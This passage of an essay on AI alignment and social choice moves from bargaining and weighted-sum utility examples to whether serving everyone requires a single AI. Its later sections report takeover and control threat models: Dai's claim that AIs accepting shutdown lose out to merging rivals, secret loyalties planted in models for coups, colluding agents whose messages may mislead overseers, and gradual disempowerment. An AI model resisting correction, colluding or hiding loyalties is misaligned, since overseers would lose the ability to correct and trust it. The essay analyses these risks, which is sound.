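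The product depends instead on where each person's zero is. Adding 5 to both of the second person's original utilities changes the options to (10, 6) and (4, 9), and the unequal option now has the higher product, 60 to 36. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later explanation, notes that multiplying the utilities directly assumes that everyone would get zero utility without an agreement.

In Nash's version, each person's zero is what they would get if the talks failed, which rewards people who are good at fighting. Suppose the paperclip agent would win a fight half the time and the staple agent only a tenth of the time. If the paperclip agent's chance in the lottery is q, the product is (q − 0.5) × (0.9 − q), which is highest when q is 0.7, so the stronger fighter gets a 70 percent chance. The two agents may have to accept this, but most people would hardly call it fair.

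Garrabrant's main example against independence is a married couple who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California that would matter a great deal to him, and the chance of an offer is 80 percent. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 | 15 |
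| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.2 | 16.4 | 52.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3 | 17 | 51 |

Alice and Bob choose Boston if California isn't a possibility. If California is possible, they choose Atlanta as their second choice, because Bob already has an excellent chance of getting what he wants and Alice should get something too. Independence forbids this, because both plans include the same 80 percent chance of California, which shouldn't affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston.

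Suppose that Bob doesn't get the offer. If the couple recalculated, they would compare 15 for Boston with 8 for Atlanta and pay a penny to switch, like the agent in Yudkowsky's example who pays to move a switch back and forth. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't recalculate, because they agreed on Atlanta when Bob still had a chance at the job, and they still count that chance in his favor. This protects them from the money pump, but Bob has to accept a sacrifice because of a job he never got.

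The couple's plan is Pareto optimal, so by Critch's result some weighted sum would also have chosen it. With these numbers, the weights that select the same plan as the product give Alice's utility about five times the weight of Bob's when California is possible, and less than twice when it isn't. Garrabrant's rule changes the weights when people's prospects change, while Critch's changes them when people's predictions succeed or fail. Harsanyi's theorem is still the reason to keep the weights fixed, but only for a group that accepts independence and agrees on the odds.

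Giving up independence has a drawback that doesn't depend on money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, examines rules that give extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. Ranking plans by the product of expected utilities is such a rule when the utilities measure well-being, because it gives the same order as adding the logarithms of those expected utilities.

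Suppose a coin toss determines which of two choices a group will face. After heads, it can give Alice and Bob 4 each, or give Alice 7 and Bob 2. After tails, it can give them 4 each, or give Alice 2 and Bob 7. If the group waits for the toss and then picks the option with the larger product of payoffs, it will choose the equal option either way, because 16 is more than 14. Applying this product rule one choice at a time therefore gives Alice and Bob an expected payoff of 4 each, when always choosing the unequal option would give them 4.5 each.

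The group could avoid this by settling on a plan before the toss and keeping to it, as Garrabrant's couple do. The unequal plan then wins, because 4.5 × 4.5 is 20.25, more than 4 × 4. But after heads the group has to give Alice 7 and Bob 2 when it could have given them 4 each, so a rule meant to help whoever is worse off now helps Alice at Bob's expense. Gustafsson also asks why the group should calculate from any particular moment in the past. If Alice chooses after heads and Bob chooses after tails, and each calculates from their own first decision, both will choose the equal option and end up with the worse plan. Two people who added utilities with equal weights would both choose the unequal option, because its total is 9 rather than 8, and they wouldn't have to agree on a starting point.

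## Whether serving everyone requires a single AI

Two people who add up utilities with the same weights can act separately and still carry out one plan. Caspar Oesterheld applied this idea to civilizations too far apart to communicate. He argued that they would gain the most from cooperating if they all maximized the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose each of two civilizations can make either 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. Each gets 10 if both work for themselves, but 30 if both maximize the equally weighted sum, because each then works for the other. They follow the rule in claim 2 without a common authority.

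### A weighted sum that nobody calculates

Separate agents can also maximize a weighted sum without trying to. Suppose Ann owns 12 apples and 6 loaves of bread, and Bob owns 6 loaves. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their apples plus the logarithm of their loaves, so both want some of each. Because there are 12 apples and 12 loaves in total, one apple will trade for one loaf in a competitive market. Bob swaps 3 loaves for 3 apples. He ends up with 3 of each, and Ann with 9 of each.

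Their division of the food gives the highest possible value of 3 × Ann's utility + 1 × Bob's utility, though neither of them calculated it. The weights match the 18 items Ann brought to the market and the 6 Bob brought. The economist Takashi Negishi proved a general version of this result in 1960. Under standard conditions, a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, with larger weights for people to whom an extra dollar matters less, usually the rich. A government that wanted equal weights could give Ann's 6 loaves to Bob before trading began. Ann would then swap 6 apples for 6 of Bob's loaves, and each would have 6 apples and 6 loaves.

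Unlike the weights Harsanyi's decision-maker uses, the market's weights depend on what each person brings to trade. If mice eat half of Bob's loaves before he trades, the market's weights move from 3:1 to 5:1 because he brings less. Harsanyi's decision-maker would keep them at 3:1 and shift more of the loss to Ann. Each market outcome still maximizes some weighted sum. As with the parliament that Mennen's commenters discussed, some set of weights also fits any bargain that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else, provided the bargainers can use lotteries.

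### Where bargains and markets fail

Negishi's result requires that nobody is large enough to set prices, that everyone knows what they are buying, and that no trade harms an outsider. A company that releases an unsafe AI breaks the last condition, since it endangers people who never bought anything from it. In principle those people could pay the company to be careful, but billions of people can't negotiate a deal together.

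Bargaining has its own drawbacks. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) notes that two corporations that want to cooperate have to haggle, enforce their contracts, and give up some good deals because one side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose a used machine is worth 20 to its owner if it is faulty and 80 if it is sound, and 30 or 90 to a buyer. Either way, a sale would create a gain of 10. But if half the machines are faulty and the buyer can't tell which, he will pay at most 60. No owner of a sound machine will accept that, so only the faulty machines are sold.

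Enforcement matters even when both sides have the same full information. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with 90 percent probability, and fighting would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with B surrendering on any number but ten and A leaving B alone on a ten. But if nothing enforces the deal, A can attack even after a ten. That would raise B's chance of being conquered to 99 percent, so B won't agree to roll.

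Greater intelligence may not remove these problems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining could break down even between aligned superintelligent AIs, and looks for ways their developers could coordinate beforehand.

### AIs that merge

Corporations can avoid some of the costs of trading by merging, but then they have to stop managers and employees from pursuing their own interests. Dai thought that AIs might not have this difficulty. Unlike countries A and B, two AIs could build a third that maximizes a compromise between their utility functions, check its code together, and hand it everything they control.

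In 2019 Dai drew two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, one of which concerns a proposal by Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people living among far more capable robots to a retiree choosing a country, who cares less about the locals' values than about whether they respect her property. He argued that if the robots use the same law among themselves, they have their own reasons to maintain it, and the humans are safe. Dai answered that AIs that can merge won't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect anyone.

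The other consequence is that AIs that let people correct them will be at a disadvantage if merging brings a large advantage. An AI that accepts shutdown by a human could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI would have to either accept shutdown or not.

This is a serious argument for expecting a single AI, and it predicts that the AI would maximize a weighted sum, but only of the utilities of the AIs that merged. If one wanted paperclips and the other staples, people would have no weight in the sum. There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. An AI built from a neural network may have no utility function that another AI could read and check. Software that can copy itself and hide may be harder to hold to an agreement than a person with one body. Merging makes a deal easier to enforce, but the two AIs must first agree on the weights, which gives each a reason to exaggerate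 what it could win by fighting.

The argument in Dai's sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, doesn't depend on utility functions. Companies gain from being large, but their internal conflicts grow faster than their staff. Ten people form 45 pairs whose goals might conflict, and a hundred people form 4,950. If every worker were a copy of one AI that did what the chief executive wanted, most of that friction would disappear and the company could keep growing. If output were all that mattered, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run everything. He thought a country might reach the same conclusion, nationalize its whole economy under an AI loyal to its leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do so.

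*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, makes the opposite case about efficiency. It revives an old objection to central planning, that no planner can gather and process enough information about what everyone wants, and cites work in which markets need exponentially less computation than a planner. This counts against one AI that calculates everything in one place, but much less against Dai's company, whose copies could divide up the work and charge each other prices. Dai's argument is limited as a case for claim 3 for a different reason. The AI he describes is efficient because it serves one person or a small group, and he gives no reason why that person or group would share.

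### Dangers that need a common enforcer

Security, the original reason for the Sysop, is still the best reason for some kind of central power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and once drawn it can't be put back. He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment.

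Another black ball might be a weapon that gives such an advantage to whoever strikes first that states use it, even though they would all be better off if none did. Bostrom concluded that a general defense would need policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction and a reliable way to settle the gravest conflicts between states, both of which the world lacks. For the policing, he sketched a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious movements, and officers watch the flagged video. It would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of what the world produces.

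It is a frightening proposal, and Bostrom didn't endorse it. He set out one consideration in its favor and left open whether it would be good overall. But even on his account, the world needs these institutions only for narrow purposes. The police have to stop acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and the global institutions need only enough power to resolve disputes that could devastate civilization. An inspectorate can look for hidden warheads without ranking schools against hospitals, so it doesn't need a utility function that covers every outcome.

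The enforcer also doesn't have to be one agent. Bostrom wrote that either a dominant superpower or strong multilateral institutions could do the job. He warned, as he had in 2005, that a world government that went bad might be impossible to replace. To reduce this risk, he suggested a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission. If five parties decide independently and each would approve an abuse 20 percent of the time, all five would approve it about 0.03 percent of the time. But they would also sometimes block action that the world needs. If each approves a justified intervention 95 percent of the time, all five do so only 77 percent of the time. That may be too low for a danger that could kill billions, which is the real attraction of a single decision-maker.

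Bostrom also doubted that governments could wait for a black ball and then agree on what to do. At the peak of the Cold War, 70,000 nuclear warheads were ready for use. Although both sides knew the danger, decades of talks achieved only limited disarmament.

### Sharing control

Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that a single powerful AI is an unstable starting point. Once someone can direct such a system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger therefore think the world is likely to end up with many AIs and many people directing them, which they call the multiplicity thesis. They complain that most safety research studies one person with one AI.

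They don't reject the idea of a shared AI. If several governments can steer one system together, they have less reason to race each other, which is the hope behind Critch's work on shifting weights. Sharing can also restrain recklessness. Suppose a political project would raise one group's utility by 6 but expose everyone to a danger that lowers its utility by 4. Acting alone, the group would go ahead. Now suppose a second group faces the same danger and gains nothing, and the two decide together using a weighted sum of their utilities with equal weights. The total is 6 − 4 − 4 = −2, so they reject the project.

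Many AIs that depend on each other are harder to control than one. A shutdown procedure that is safe when one AI follows it may be dangerous when they all follow it at once, just as a hospital can manage when one doctor stays home sick but not when all of them do. A partial shutdown can be worse, because the AIs still running may rely on ones that have stopped, like a pilot taking off just after every air traffic controller has stopped work.

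Critch and Krueger leave open whether people could handle these problems with ordinary diplomacy. The Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in May 2010, competing trading programs set off a stock market crash that nobody had planned. Critch and Krueger recommend doing the technical work for settings with many people and many AIs before anyone needs it.

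### Norms for each job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to both the goal and the means. They doubt that any developer able to build a single AI that estimates everyone's preferences and optimizes the total would make it impartial, because developers answer to investors and governments. They expect "a tyranny of creator values" instead.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that people negotiate standards for each role an AI fills. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories. If most say yes, adding up their answers favors the model. But the users said only what they would enjoy, not what is fair, so a negotiated standard could still give copyright holders a veto. The paper points out that developers already do something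 like this when they ask raters whether an answer is harmful rather than whether they like it.

People may fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each group can use its own standards where an AI barely affects outsiders, and that elsewhere, agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everyone's utilities. The second point is convincing for traffic rules but much less so for rules about weapons. They also suggest that AIs could follow standards that people *would* agree to. But then someone has to predict that hypothetical agreement, which is what made coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) so hard to specify.

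In May 2025, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, went further and questioned whether people's values would converge even under ideal conditions. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing...*, they call the belief in such convergence the Axiom of Rational Convergence and trace it to Yudkowsky's essay on CEV. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the axiom, the task changes from finding out what humanity really wants to helping people who will go on disagreeing live together, as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise already do.

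This is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who planned for the case where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. A fairer criticism is that CEV lets people's idealized wishes override their actual ones, which anyone whose outlook doesn't fit the idealization may experience as coercion. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the AIs they use, with authority divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. A joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant is out of place in technical support, so a single AI that has to suit every setting will be bland in all of them.

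They think the danger from power-seeking AI is that any one system or alliance might succeed, so they put more trust in institutions that check each other than in perfecting one AI's goals. Yet one of their own examples of a working institution is the US government's enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, which made local communities obey a higher authority. A patchwork of institutions sometimes needs a final authority, though that authority can be a court with limited jurisdiction.

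The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came to pluralism through the debate over AI risk. In a series of essays that began in January 2024, he noticed that the usual reasons for fearing an AI with slightly wrong values also apply to people. In one of them, *Being nicer than Clippy*, he describes a drift toward treating more and more agents, humans included, as unfit to optimize the universe for their own values, even after reflection. If that distrust is right, it also applies to whoever designs the single AI. In another essay, he adds that tolerance and inclusion are among our values. A plan to carry out what people want would have to count their wish that nobody, including a machine acting for them, should have that much control.

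### Rules for a market of agents

Leaving power divided doesn't make the result safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited AIs, with no one deciding to build it. To write a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze the trend, though none of them could do the whole job. A large enough network might be able to do nearly anything a person can, and it might reach that point without anyone noticing.

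Testing each agent separately would miss this. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to design the market in which the agents deal with each other. Their proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies such markets by whether someone planned them and by how freely they connect to the human economy. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before a risky job, it would post a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches worse. Such a fee is one way to repair a condition that Negishi's result requires. If transactions suddenly sped up, automatic brakes would slow the agents concerned or pause the whole market.

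They think this could be easier to govern than a single superintelligence, because overseers can watch messages and payments between agents but can't easily inspect the reasoning inside one system. That seems right as long as the messages mean what they appear to mean. Agents can also collude, and trading algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. A stable cluster of agents might start to act as one, so the design includes monitoring for such clusters and taxes on excessive accumulations of computing power.

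The market also needs an operator who can register agents and stop them, a small version of Bostrom's enforcer. The operator doesn't rank outcomes for society, but whoever can stop the agents has a great deal of power.

### Coups with few helpers

A group of people could deliberately use AI to end a plural order. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published "AI-Enabled Coups". They argued that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. If AIs can do those jobs, he no longer needs these people's cooperation. He might order the military to use systems that obey him personally, or a developer might build a secret loyalty into a model that others later install. A small group might also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a takeover.

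The risk of capture complicates claim 3. A single governing AI would be an extremely valuable target, and nothing of similar power could resist whoever captured it. But having many AIs helps only if they are independent. If ten ministries run copies of one model with a hidden loyalty, all ten copies share it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers let outsiders audit models for such loyalties, and that several parties, not just one leader, have access to the strongest systems. Anthropic's constitution adds a safeguard in the model itself, which is that Claude is supposed to refuse orders to help someone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or official might.

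### When nobody needs people's work

The main objection to plural designs is that people could lose control without any coup. "Gradual Disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit, Krueger and four colleagues published in January 2025, starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on those people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, the pressure to keep people satisfied weakens, even if every AI does what its owner asks. Critch and Krueger had raised the related worry in 2020 that AIs might cooperate with each other so well that their economy leaves humans out.

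Competition speeds this up. Suppose two equally large companies differ only in that one has people approve its important decisions. It grows by 5 percent a year and its rival by 10 percent. After 50 years, the company with human approval makes up about 9 percent of their combined size. Its owners may foresee this and drop the approvals, although they would have preferred that both companies keep them.

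In the example of Ann and Bob, Bob's utility counted in the market's sum because he had bread to trade. If all he can sell is his labor, and an AI does the same work for almost nothing, his weight falls toward zero. The market may still be efficient in the economist's sense, since nobody can make Bob better off without taking something from Ann, but that efficiency doesn't protect him.

Defenders of plural designs have several replies. Governments can give everyone a share in the AI economy, or tax it and distribute the proceeds, which would change what people bring to the market, as when Bob receives loaves before trading begins. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, so that caution isn't always a disadvantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect self-interested developers to accept common rules when breaking them is costly. These replies all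 depend on people keeping enough political power to make the rules, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. A country that adopts such measures alone may also fall behind others, so the rules would need international enforcement. That enforcement could be as narrow as arms inspection, but states would have to set it up while they still depend on their citizens.

A single AI would stop the race between companies and between countries. But it would need people's work, taxes and consent even less than competing companies do, so people's welfare would depend entirely on the AI's goals and on whoever could still correct those goals.
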